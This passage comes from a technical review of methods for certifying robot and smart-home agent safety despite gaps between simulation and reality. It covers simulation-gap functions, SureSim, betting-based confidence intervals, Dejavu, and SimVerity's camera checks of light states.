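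Vincent and colleagues tested these bounds entirely in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One test used a four-legged robot called Ant, which failed if its body rose too high or sank too low. The researchers made the robot's starting position more or less variable than the certificate assumed, and treated the altered simulation as reality. They tried allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points for the increase in failures. Whenever the true increase was within the allowance, the bound held at least as often as promised. This confirms the mathematics, but simulated tests can't show which allowance a physical robot would need.

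### Choosing the best of several controllers

Vincent and colleagues also warn against choosing a controller by its simulated bound. If a tester computes bounds for 100 identical controllers and picks the lowest, that bound will probably be too low, because it comes from the luckiest set of runs. If the tester chooses among m controllers and each bound has confidence 1 − δ, the chosen bound is guaranteed a confidence of only (1 − δ)^m. To guarantee 1 − δ for the chosen bound, each bound needs a confidence of (1 − δ)^(1/m).

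The researchers showed this with a simulated hand turning an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They chose among 20 plans, using 30 runs of each, and wanted a bound that held 80% of the time. Only the corrected bound held that often.

The warning applies to Akella and colleagues, who tried at least ten controllers for each robot before finding one that passed. If ten controllers were all just under 99% safe, there could be up to a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Correcting for ten attempts would raise the requirement from about 300 clean simulated runs to 525. The team also ran 20,000 simulated scenarios for each final controller, which supported the original result. The correction accounts for luck in choosing a controller, but not for simulator errors that affect every run.

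### Limits that vary with the robot's state

A single limit such as Λ applies the worst mismatch everywhere, even where the simulator predicts well. A wheeled robot might match its model closely on a straight line but poorly in a sharp turn. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) therefore replaces the single limit with a *simulation-gap function*, γ(s, u), which gives a separate limit for each state and command.

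However, they measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator, which stands in for reality. Suppose the simulator's prediction of a robot's position can be off by 3 centimetres, and the model's prediction can differ from the simulator's by 5 centimetres. The real robot could then be 8 centimetres from where the model predicts, but γ would cover only 5.

To find γ, the researchers compare the two predictions on a fine grid of states and fit a function that is at least as large as every mismatch. To cover states between the grid points, they add the grid spacing multiplied by a limit on how fast the mismatch and the fitted function can change. They claim "100% correctness guarantees" for the result, but they use a finite number of samples to estimate how fast the mismatch can change. If a wheel suddenly loses grip between two grid points, the true mismatch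 could exceed γ.

In one test, two controllers had to keep a pendulum within a set range. The one designed without γ worked in the mathematical model but let the pendulum leave the range in the high-fidelity simulator. The one designed with γ kept it inside, but from fewer starting positions. A finer grid gives a tighter limit. Reducing the spacing from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest gap in the pendulum's angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056.

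Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network for γ, so engineers don't have to guess the function's form. They tested it on a simulated robot that can drive in any direction. The robot hit an obstacle in the high-fidelity simulator without γ, but avoided the obstacles and reached its target when γ was included.

The allowance for unsampled states can be larger than the mismatch the researchers measured. Along one axis of the robot's 3-by-3 area, the optimisation gave a limit of 0.11 at the sampled states. The allowance for the states in between, calculated from the published settings, is about 0.20. The combined limit of 0.31 is slightly more than 0.30, the farthest the robot could be told to move along that axis in one step.

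These versions assume that the high-fidelity simulator gives the same result every time. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) instead added random variation to the sensors and motors of a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point. The robot collided 44 times under a controller designed with the earlier γ and never under one designed with a new γ that accounts for this variation.

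The new guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because its stated probability of 95.95% applies only to the average path over many runs. If half of a robot's runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right, the average path still goes safely down the middle. The 1,000 collision-free runs are better evidence about individual paths. They show, with 95% confidence, that the simulated collision rate from that starting point is below 0.3%.

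### From differences in motion to differences in outcomes

A limit on the mismatch in motion can imply a limit on the gap in failure rates. Suppose that, over a whole run, the real robot's clearance from every obstacle is always within B of its simulated clearance. If the simulated robot never comes within B of anything, the real one can't collide. Every false clearance must therefore come from a simulated run that passed with a clearance of B or less, so

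real failure rate − simulated failure rate ≤ share of simulated runs that pass with a clearance of B or less.

This requires the simulated scenarios to occur as often as they do in real use. The limit B must also allow for everything that affects clearance, including sensor errors and the movements of other people. If the gap could exceed B on 1% of runs, the tester would have to add another percentage point.

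The resulting limit is often far too cautious. Suppose 0.5% of simulated trips end in a collision and another 4% pass with a clearance of 10 centimetres or less. If B is 10 centimetres, the real collision rate could be as high as 4.5%. But the largest error may occur only on wet cobblestones, and some errors push the robot away from obstacles. If only one in twenty of the narrow passes became a collision, and the simulated collisions also happened in reality, the real rate would be 0.7%. The gap would then be 0.2 percentage points, compared with a calculated limit of 4.

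Extending a one-step error limit to a whole run can make it much more conservative. Suppose each step adds an error of at most 1 centimetre. If the controller removes a tenth of the accumulated error at every step, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres. If the error instead grows by 2% per step, the limit after 200 steps is about 26 metres, which is too large to be useful for a robot on a pavement.

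In the GoMentum driving tests, the average deviations between simulated and real paths exceeded the largest simulated safety margin. A worst-case argument therefore could not show that any of the tested scenarios was safe, even though the simulated and real verdicts matched in 19 of 23 runs.

If a limit on the gap between simulated and real motion holds for every state and command, engineers can reuse it after redesigning the controller or rearranging the obstacles. They can't do the same with a measured difference in failure rates, which applies only to one controller and one mix of scenarios.

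### Whether the assumed limit holds

The main objection to all these certificates is that they may not hold if the assumed limit is wrong or if the robot operates in conditions unlike those in which the limit was measured. Akella and colleagues sampled real motion by sending the robot to random places and giving it random commands. A controller avoiding obstacles chooses its commands differently. Suppose sharp turns make up 2% of the sampled commands, and the mismatch exceeds the limit Λ in all of those turns and nowhere else. The limit then covers 98% of samples, but if sharp turns make up 30% of the commands on an obstacle course, it covers only 70% of steps there. More samples from the original distribution would not correct this.

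Akella and colleagues accept that engineers will have to design a suitable sampling distribution for each robot, and they expect much of the future work to focus on this. Their main evidence that the approach works in practice is the 50 successful hardware runs.

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that no simulator is exact and that choosing α may be difficult. They present the allowance as a principled way to be cautious when a simulator is known to be inaccurate. The allowance makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can ask for evidence that α is large enough. But paired trials are an inefficient way to get that evidence, as with the certificate for 1 collision in 10,000 trips. Supporting an α of one percentage point would take about 300 paired trials, and 300 real trips without a collision would by themselves give a tighter bound than the 2.05% from the simulator.

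For the simulation-gap functions, Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the high-fidelity simulator closely matches reality, and leave measurements against real-world data to future work.

A limit on the gap can also cover the wrong quantity. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, points out that a robot may place objects accurately on real hardware and still exceed its force limits. A small mismatch in position would not reveal the excess force. The survey recommends making the reality gap part of the safety argument. That would include stating which differences the limit covers.

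Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make a similar objection to methods that train a robot for a range of possible environments. The guarantee from such a method depends on the assumed range and does not certify a particular controller in the place where it will operate. They propose a test on real data that assumes no limit on the simulator's error.

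## Robot certificates that combine simulation with real trials

A tester doesn't have to assume a limit on the sim-to-real gap if real trials can correct for it. Three recent methods combine simulation with real trials. SureSim uses paired simulated and real trials to correct the simulated average. A method based on betting uses simulation only to decide how to analyse real results. Dejavu uses simulation to train a new robot controller, then evaluates that controller using real runs of an older one. With all three methods, the tester needs more real data if the simulator is poor, but the certificate remains valid.

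### Correcting the simulated average

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduce SureSim. In its simplest version, the tester runs n paired trials and simulates another N scenarios drawn from the same distribution. The estimate of the real average is

(average of f_sim over the N extra scenarios) + (average of f_real − f_sim over the n paired trials).

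This uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines a few careful measurements with many easily produced predictions. Astronomers, for example, can use it to combine a small set of galaxies classified by people with a large set classified by software.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true average. The first term averages to E_P[f_sim] and the second to E_P[f_real] − E_P[f_sim], so the simulator's average cancels out whatever its value, leaving E_P[f_real]. If a simulator never shows a collision, the first term is 0 and the second is the collision rate in the real trials. The tester gains nothing from the simulator in that case, but the estimate is still unbiased.

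The cancellation works only if the paired and extra scenarios come from the same distribution as real use. The tester must also stop changing the simulator before seeing the paired results. Otherwise, an engineer could tune the simulator to match those results, reducing the correction to zero without making the simulator accurate in other scenarios.

### When pairing reduces the number of trials

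An unbiased estimate is useful only if it is also precise. Since the paired and extra scenarios are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(f_real − f_sim)/n + Var(f_sim)/N.

More simulation shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. With real trials alone, the variance would be Var(f_real)/n. So with enough simulation, pairing lowers the variance if the paired differences vary less than the real outcomes.

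For pass-or-fail scores, the square of f_real − f_sim is 1 when the outcomes disagree and 0 when they agree, so the average square is the disagreement rate, d. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the average difference is the gap, so

Var(f_real − f_sim) = d − gap².

In the road-crossing example, the delivery robot collides on 1.0% of trips in reality and on 0.4% in simulation when the simulator uses the real mix of trips. The gap is 0.6 percentage points. The variance of the real outcomes is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

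Suppose first that every simulated collision also happens in reality. The simulated and real outcomes then disagree on 0.6% of trips, and the variance of their difference is 0.006 − 0.006² ≈ 0.0060. This is 40% lower than the variance of the real outcomes, so with unlimited simulation, 1,000 paired trials would be as precise as about 1,660 real trials alone.

If simulated and real collisions occur independently, the outcomes disagree on about 1.39% of trips. The variance of their difference is about 0.0139, 40% higher than the variance of the real outcomes. The tester would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulator, even though the simulator's failure rate and the gap are the same as before.

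When failures are rare, pairing helps only if more than about half of the simulated failures also happen in reality. The earlier driving tests fall on both sides of this line. At GoMentum, five of the eight simulated failures also occurred on the track, and the formula gives a variance 14% lower than for the track results alone. The small car that had to avoid obstacles produced no failures in common with its simulator, and pairing would have more than doubled the variance. (Neither team chose its runs at random from ordinary driving, so these figures only illustrate the formula.)

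A perfect simulator can also make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example of a robot that fails at random on 5% of runs in every scenario, single real and simulated runs disagree 9.5% of the time, so pairing doubles the variance. Simulating each scenario many times and using the average as f_sim avoids this. The average would be close to 0.05 in every scenario, so subtracting it would add almost no variance. It wouldn't reduce the variance either, because the simulator could not predict which runs would fail.

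Chen and Weng point out that the ideal simulator for SureSim differs from reality by the same amount in every trial. For example, if a simulator always scored the robot 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1, a few paired trials would reveal the error exactly.

### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they used a public collection of more than 2,100 digital objects. A real attempt scored 0 if the arm never grasped the object, 1 if it completed the task, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for partial success. Higher scores are better here, unlike in most of the earlier examples.

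They evaluated two *policies*, the rules by which a robot chooses its actions. One was a neural network trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. To reduce noise in the simulated scores, they averaged 20 simulated attempts for each real starting position, moving the object slightly each time.

| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three easier positions |
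|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, same scenarios | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of paired differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

*Each test used 60 paired trials, and the figures are averages over 100 random selections of those trials.*

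For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have required more real trials. The saving in the table is the share of those trials that SureSim avoided. The variances suggest a saving of nearly half, but the actual saving was smaller, at least partly because a difference can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. An interval guaranteed for small samples has to allow for that wider range.

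In one check with π0, the researchers reused their digital objects to run up to 50,000 extra simulations, but SureSim's intervals stopped narrowing within about 5,000. After that, the number of real trials, 60, limited the precision.

In the last column of the table, the robot almost always succeeded, so its real scores barely varied, and subtracting the simulated scores added more variation than it removed. Safety tests are likely to be similar, because a robot that is nearly ready for release also succeeds almost every time. Pairing would help in those tests only if the simulator could predict which trials would fail.

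The experiments also only approximately meet the requirement that all scenarios come from one distribution. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the researchers' own objects but 0.772 on the digital collection. If the digital objects were harder, SureSim would underestimate the real score by almost five percentage points. Badithela and colleagues say a proper test would need a large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, which doesn't yet exist.

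*Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related technique called a *control variate*. It subtracts only a fraction of the simulated score, which the tester chooses from the observed correlation between simulated and real scores. With an uninformative simulator, the fraction would be close to zero, so the simulator would do little harm. But the tester has to estimate the correlation from only a few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with a known average, its intervals sometimes missed that average more often than they should, especially with a lot of simulation. SureSim's intervals met their stated confidence throughout.

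Other researchers have begun to use the paired approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) includes the same estimator in a system for evaluating robots that handle objects, and reconstructs each real scene as a detailed 3D model for the simulator.

### Betting against possible failure rates

Pairing is impractical when a tester can't recreate each real trial in simulation. Chen and Weng's method doesn't need pairs, because its estimate doesn't include simulated results. The method starts with every possible value of the true average and uses real trials to rule out as many as possible.

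For each candidate value m, the tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each real trial, the tester chooses a stake λ. After observing the outcome y, the tester multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − m).

A negative stake is a bet that the outcome will be lower than m, and a positive stake is a bet that it will be higher. The stake must lie between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m so that the wealth never becomes negative.

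If m is the true average, y − m is zero on average, so the game is fair and the wealth does not tend to grow. Wealth that starts at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). The tester rejects a candidate when its wealth reaches 20. This rejects the true average at most 5% of the time, so the remaining candidates form a 95% confidence interval.

Simulation helps the tester choose the stakes. If a simulator predicts an average of s with variance v, the stake is

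λ = (s − m)/(v + (s − m)²),

which the tester may scale down for caution and must keep within the permitted range. The stake is large when the prediction is far from m and has a small variance.

Suppose a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of 50%, so m = 0.5. An accurate simulator predicts a failure rate of 10%. A pass-or-fail score with that average has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the stake is −0.4/(0.09 + 0.16) = −1.6. A real pass (y = 0) then multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and a real failure (y = 1) multiplies it by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If a poor simulator predicts a failure rate of 90%, the stake is +1.6, so a real pass multiplies the wealth by 0.2 and a real failure multiplies it by 1.8.

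| Real outcome | Wealth, accurate simulator | Wealth, poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 | 1 |
| Pass | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Pass | 3.24 | 0.04 |
| Failure | 0.648 | 0.072 |

With the accurate simulator, six passes in a row would raise the wealth to 34, and the tester could rule out a failure rate of 50%. With the poor simulator, the same six passes would reduce the wealth almost to zero, so the tester could not rule out that rate and the interval would be wider than necessary.

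The interval would still be valid. If the true failure rate were 50%, passes and failures would be equally likely, and the average multiplier would be (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1 with either simulator, so a bad prediction could not make the bet profitable on average. This holds only if the tester chooses each stake before seeing the outcome.

The tester can hedge by using many simulators and shifting trust towards those that best predict the real outcomes. Suppose the tester starts with equal trust in the two simulators above. Their combined prediction is 50%, so the first stake against m = 0.5 is zero. After one real pass, with the learning rate set to 1, trust in the accurate simulator rises to about 99%. The next stake is then about −1.6, and a second pass raises the tester's wealth to 1.8, so including the poor simulator has delayed this gain by one trial.

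The guarantee also holds simultaneously after every trial, so a tester can check the interval after each result and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. An ordinary confidence interval is designed for a fixed number of trials, so stopping at a favourable moment would make its stated confidence too high.

No choice of simulators lets the method certify a very low failure rate with few real trials. Each trial without a failure multiplies the tester's wealth by at most 1/(1 − m). For a failure rate m of 1 in 10,000, the wealth takes about 30,000 such trials to reach 20, the same number as without a simulator.

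### How much narrower the betting certificates were

Chen and Weng tested the method on artificial data and on three physical robots:

- A humanoid robot followed commands from a joystick, and the researchers measured the error in its speed and direction.
- A robot arm on a moving base searched for small targets, a stand-in for inserting pegs into holes. The results came from 48 runs published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
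- A four-legged robot stood still while a 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum struck it, and the researchers measured how far it shifted and turned.

The paper compares its certificates with those from nine other procedures. It reviews several procedures that use only real data, including Hoeffding's inequality and betting with stakes based on earlier real outcomes, and a method by Vincent and colleagues that assumes a limit on the sim-to-real gap. The new certificates were 51.6% narrower on average (±16%). They were 32.26% narrower (±8%) with at most 30 real samples and 10% narrower (±3%) with at most 10.

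These averages combine strong and weak alternatives, so the improvement over the best alternative must be smaller than the average. Hoeffding's inequality is easy to improve on because it ignores how much the outcomes vary and often gives very wide intervals. The comparison also leaves out SureSim, which the researchers could apply only to the humanoid, and the standard t-test, which sometimes gave narrower intervals but doesn't guarantee its stated confidence for data like these.

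The results also provide little evidence about the value of simulating a particular robot. For the robot arm and the four-legged robot, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with no connection to either machine. The largest set contained 756 distributions, each represented only by its average and variance. Such a set covers so many possibilities that some will be close to the truth, and the real results quickly show which. A deliberately biased set of seven still narrowed the certificates by 22.9% on average, but the spread of ±60% suggests that the certificates were sometimes wider than the alternatives.

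Only the humanoid test used a physics simulator of the robot itself. Three versions of the simulator with different physical settings performed about as well as much larger artificial sets, and narrowed the interval faster in the first few trials. This suggests that a realistic simulator is most useful when there is the least real data.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng describe an earlier method that uses bets to weight the real outcomes and produces a single estimate with no interval. In tests on a small robot arm that had to move a bucket 102 millimetres, most versions of the method estimated the average placement error more accurately than an ordinary average of the same real trials, but the version with a biased set of simulators did not. Weighting outcomes by the size of the bet can bias the estimate, and the researchers accept some bias in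 exchange for lower variance. The later certificate avoids this bias by using the bets only to reject candidate values.

### Judging a new policy from an old one's runs

SureSim and the betting certificate both require real trials of the system under test, which could be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess avoid this with Dejavu. Engineers keep an older policy, already known to be safe, in service and record its runs. They train a new policy, the candidate, in simulation. Before the candidate controls the robot, they use the old policy's real runs to estimate how the candidate would perform.

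The estimate uses importance weighting, which the driving studies used to correct for testing too many dangerous scenarios. Here it corrects for the difference between the two policies' actions. Suppose that at a road crossing the old policy waits 80% of the time and goes 20% of the time, and that 10% of its crossings end in a near-miss, so its overall near-miss rate is 2%. A candidate policy would go 40% of the time. Each recorded run in which the robot went gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the weighted near-miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 4%. This matches the rate the candidate would have, which is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

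For a run with several decisions, the tester multiplies the weights:

weight = product over all steps so far of (candidate's probability of the recorded action)/(old policy's probability of it).

The probability of a run depends on the robot's choices and the world's response to them. The world's response is the same for both policies, so it cancels in the ratio. The tester needs only the two policies' probabilities for each action and doesn't have to model friction, sensors or pedestrians.

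This works only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. If the old policy never crosses in the rain, its records contain no evidence about what would happen if the candidate did. Weights can also grow quickly. If the robot goes at all ten crossings in a run, the run's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few such runs could dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore train the candidate to stay close to the old policy, which keeps most weights near 1. A large improvement may then require a series of small updates.

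### The pass rule and the shared error budget

Tangri and Calliess define safety as a limit on expected cost. Each step of a run can incur a cost, such as 1 for entering a hazardous area, and later costs count for less. The tester computes the weighted cost of each recorded run and uses a betting method to find an upper bound U on its average. The candidate passes if

U + c_late ≤ ℓ,

where ℓ is the cost limit and c_late allows for costs after the recording ends. The tester can check the rule repeatedly as new runs arrive and stop as soon as the candidate passes. If it hasn't passed once the data allowance runs out, or if it seems unlikely to, the old policy stays in service.

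The certificate gives less weight to costs that occur later in a run. In the experiments, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so a cost at step 500 of a 1,000-step run counts for only 0.7% as much as the same cost at the start. A robot that entered hazardous areas only late in its runs could easily stay below the limit.

A developer who keeps updating a robot needs a guarantee that covers every update. If each test allowed a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the total allowance would reach 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead divides one fixed error budget among all the tests. The first test gets 1/2 of the budget, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are.

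With this division alone, the tenth test would receive less than 1% of the budget and would need more data to pass the same policy. Dejavu slows the decline by passing a successful test's share on to the next test. It can do this because if the promoted policy is safe, no error has used the share, and if it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later tests can't make it fail again. After a long series of successes, each test receives about 65% of the budget. When a candidate fails, its share is used up, but the next candidate can reuse the same recorded runs.

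In the experiments, the budget was 7.5%, with another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The guarantee is therefore that, with at least 90% probability, no policy that ever enters service exceeds the cost limit. It depends on several assumptions:

- **A safe start.** The first policy must be safe, either by design or according to a test of its own real runs.
- **Independent data.** The recorded runs must be independent of each other. Engineers must also not use the current policy's real runs, or the results of tests on those runs, to train or choose a candidate. An engineer who looks at why one candidate failed and adjusts the next one to pass would break this rule.
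- **Bounded weights.** No run's weight may exceed a known maximum. Dejavu reduces any larger weight to that maximum, which makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is.

A poor simulator doesn't affect these assumptions, but it does increase the number of test runs needed. If the simulator underestimates costs, the candidates it produces have real costs near or above the limit. Once random variation in the weighted costs dominates, halving the margin below the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to pass.

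### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard problems. In one, a two-legged runner had to move quickly without exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In another, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazardous areas. In the third, a character had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles.

In all three experiments, the "production" environment was a second version of the simulator with different settings, such as stronger motors or a lower chance that a move on the ice would succeed. The researchers deliberately made the training simulator optimistic. The experiments therefore show how Dejavu copes with known differences between two simulators, but none used a physical robot.

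Dejavu stayed within its guaranteed error rate on all three problems, and its policies performed better than those from two other safe methods, high-confidence policy improvement and SPiDR. High-confidence policy improvement also tests candidates on an older policy's runs, but it passed so few of them that performance barely improved. SPiDR trains cautiously in simulation and deploys every policy without a test. A method that learned directly in the production environment performed best but often deployed unsafe policies.

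The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times, which is too few to check a 10% limit closely. Even if no repetition had produced an unsafe policy, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

The assumption that the weights are bounded also failed. The average weight after the reduction would have stayed at 1 if no weight had exceeded the maximum of about 2.7, but it was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the robot with a goal and 0.98 for the frozen lake. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, although separate test runs of the deployed policies supported the safety results.

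Tangri and Calliess derive a limit on how far the reduction can understate the cost. If the average weight for the runner had been 0.80 at every step, that limit would be about 20, while the permitted cost is 5. The actual limit is lower because large weights take time to build up and later steps count for less. A tester who wants to rely on the guarantee would still need to calculate the actual limit and add it to the upper bound.

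Dejavu also uses a lot of real data, averaging 9.57 million steps for the runner (roughly 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps each) over a series of up to 50 tests. A fleet of robots already in service might collect that much during normal work, but a laboratory with one robot probably couldn't.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| | SureSim | Betting certificate | Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Trials of the new system, each matched with a simulation | Trials of the new system, without matching | Runs of an older safe policy, with the probability of each action |
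| Use of the simulator | Supplies part of the estimate | Helps choose the stakes | Trains the new policy |
| Effect of a poor simulator | Wider interval | Wider interval | More data needed, or more candidates rejected |
| Guarantee | An interval for the average score after a planned number of trials | An interval for the average score that is valid after every trial | A limit on the chance that any policy in service exceeds the cost limit |

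The choice of certificate depends mainly on which real data a developer can collect. A laboratory that can photograph and rebuild each scene could use SureSim, provided a small pilot study shows that the paired differences vary less than the real scores. The betting certificate suits a standardised impact test, which produces real outcomes but may have no matching simulator. A company that regularly updates robots already in service can use Dejavu, but only if its policies choose actions with some randomness and it stores the probabilities of those actions.

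All three guarantees concern averages, so none limits the failure rate on rainy crossings alone. SureSim and the betting certificate could each cover those crossings separately, but only with enough real trials in the rain.

### If conditions change after testing

None of the guarantees covers changes in real conditions after data collection. SureSim's correction is the average gap for the scenarios in the paired trials. If a wet autumn makes rainy crossings three times as common, both the gap and the real failure rate may change. A tester who recorded the weather could reweight the results to match the new mix, though they would be somewhat less precise. Reweighting can't account for conditions the trials never included, such as ice.

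The betting certificate also rejects a candidate value permanently once that value's wealth reaches 20, which is a problem if the real rate changes. With the largest possible stakes, 59 summer trips without a collision would rule out a collision rate of 5%. If the real rate then rose to 5% in winter, further testing would not bring that value back into the interval. The tester would have to notice the change and start again with new data.

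Dejavu could approve a candidate for winter based on runs recorded in summer. The old policy might also become unsafe as conditions change, and the test checks it only at the start. But the old policy keeps producing real runs, so its owner could monitor their costs and discard the older records if those costs began to rise. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems change over time and leave extending the guarantee to future work.

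## Smart-home agents checked by camera

The robot certificates assume that the outcome of each real trial is known. But someone has to decide what to measure, with which instrument and when, and for a household light the result can change within a second. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, studied this problem for smart-home agents, which are programs that use a language model to turn requests into commands for lights, plugs and other devices. They ran the same commands in a simulator and in a real home, and used a camera to check what the lights did.

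### From simulator to real lights

The simulator was SimuHome, which Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built to test smart-home agents. It models 17 types of device and follows Matter, an industry standard for how smart-home devices communicate. Time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the same starting conditions and commands always produce the same result. When a task involves changing a device, SimuHome compares the device's final state with the goal.

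Zhan and colleagues added two levels of testing in a live home. Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation program, sends commands to virtual devices at the software-only level and controls real lights and door sensors at the physical level. Most trials replayed fixed lists of commands, so an agent's choices could not cause a difference between levels in those trials.

In each session, the team recorded five frames with the light settled on and five with it settled off. The camera's evidence counted only if the median brightness of the two sets differed by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the typical variation between frames. The midpoint between the two medians then became the cut-off. For example, if a lamp measured 140 when on and 60 when off, any later frame above 100 counted as on.

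Daylight often made the camera unreliable. Two early calibration sessions failed their checks, one at dusk because the camera could not separate neighbouring lights, and one at midday because the contrast was too low. The team also discarded its first pilot session because the camera's exposure had drifted.

If the camera doesn't qualify, or part of a trial's record is missing, the audit *abstains* and gives no verdict. Abstentions don't enter the failure rates, but Zhan and colleagues report how many there were. Without that count, an audit that abstained on 90 difficult trials out of 100 and found agreement in the other ten could appear to show perfect agreement.

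### Verdict Fidelity and False Clearance Risk

SimVerity reports two rates for each property that it checks. *Verdict Fidelity* is the probability that the simulated and real verdicts agree. *False Clearance Risk* is the probability that a scenario fails in reality, given that it passed in simulation:

VF = Pr(f_real = f_sim)

FCR = Pr(f_real = 1 | f_sim = 0).

Verdict Fidelity is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. False Clearance Risk is related to the sim-to-real gap by

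gap = (share of scenarios that pass in simulation) × FCR − (share that are false alarms).

If every scenario passes in simulation, there are no false alarms, so the gap equals the False Clearance Risk. Otherwise the two can differ, because false alarms offset false clearances in the gap. In the earlier 100-scenario example, the gap was zero, but 5 of the 95 simulated passes failed in reality, a False Clearance Risk of 5.3%. The gap can even be negative while the False Clearance Risk is positive. In the GoMentum track tests, the simulator overstated failures overall, but 6.7% of simulated passes failed in reality.

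### 240 simulated passes

In the main calibration tests, SimuHome passed all 240 trials with real lights. Whether the real lights also passed depended on the property.

| What the test checks | Real failures among 240 simulated passes | False Clearance Risk |
|---|---|---|
| State when the command reports completion | 240 | 100% |
| State reported by the software after a set delay | 20 | 8.3% |
| Light seen by the camera after a set delay | 42 | 17.5% |
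| Settled state | 0 | 0% |

The camera checks found failures in 42 of 240 trials, or 17.5%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12.9% to 22.9%. The simulator passed every trial, so the gap between the simulated and camera-checked failure rates is also 17.5 percentage points. A tester who treated the 240 simulated passes as real would have calculated a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate.

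The interval assumes independent trials drawn from one distribution, but these trials repeated a few commands on two lights. The failures occurred only when the camera checked within 0.25 seconds of an "off" command. The 17.5% rate therefore depends heavily on how many trials the team ran at each delay. An agent that always checked a light immediately after switching it off would have a higher rate, and one that waited several seconds might have no false clearances.

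*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of evidence for simulators that generate video from learned models. The highest level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Zhan and colleagues present SimVerity as a way to put that level into practice, although they tested only conventional simulators. In the 240 trials, the simulated score never varied, so the correlation is undefined, but the False Clearance Risk is still easy to calculate.

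### When is a light off?

In five trials of a smaller pilot study, the team switched a light off and checked it 100 milliseconds later. The simulator passed all five, and Home Assistant usually reported the light as off, but the camera showed it still on every time. Once the light had settled, all 30 trials in that part of the pilot passed, including these five.

For the same run, f_real is therefore 1 according to the camera at 100 milliseconds and 0 once the light has settled. Both scores are correct. The settled state is enough to test a claim that the house will be dark after its owner leaves, but if the agent uses its first reading to decide what to do next, the state at that moment matters. A certificate that covers only "task success" doesn't specify which state it means.

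The result also depends on the brightness below which the camera counts a lamp as off. Suppose a lamp fades evenly to black over 0.4 seconds. A check at 0.3 seconds would pass if the cut-off were half of full brightness, which the lamp reaches after 0.2 seconds, but fail if it were a tenth, which the lamp reaches after 0.36 seconds.

In tests with a live agent, the camera also captured its image between 0.39 and 0.74 seconds after the requested moment. A light that is fading out only gets darker, so a late image can miss a failure but cannot create one. The camera check may therefore have undercounted failures at the shortest delays.

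The timing of a check can change the result even within a simulator. Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 50 requests that expressed a need indirectly, such as a complaint that a room felt sticky, and it succeeded on 44%. Some failures occurred because the model told lights to change brightness over two or three seconds, but SimuHome checked them immediately. Waiting three seconds before checking raised the success rate to 62%, even though the model's actions were the same.

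Software reports can be out of date for much longer. After someone switched on a television without using Home Assistant, the program kept reporting the television's old state. In the two cases with clear timing, the delay was at least about 160 seconds.

### Agents that depart from the script

When a live agent replaces the fixed commands, a paired trial tests the simulator only if the agent takes the same actions in simulation and in the physical trial. One agent, which planned first and then acted, took the intended actions in all 32 physical trials. The camera recorded 12 failures at short delays and none in the settled state, much the same pattern as before.

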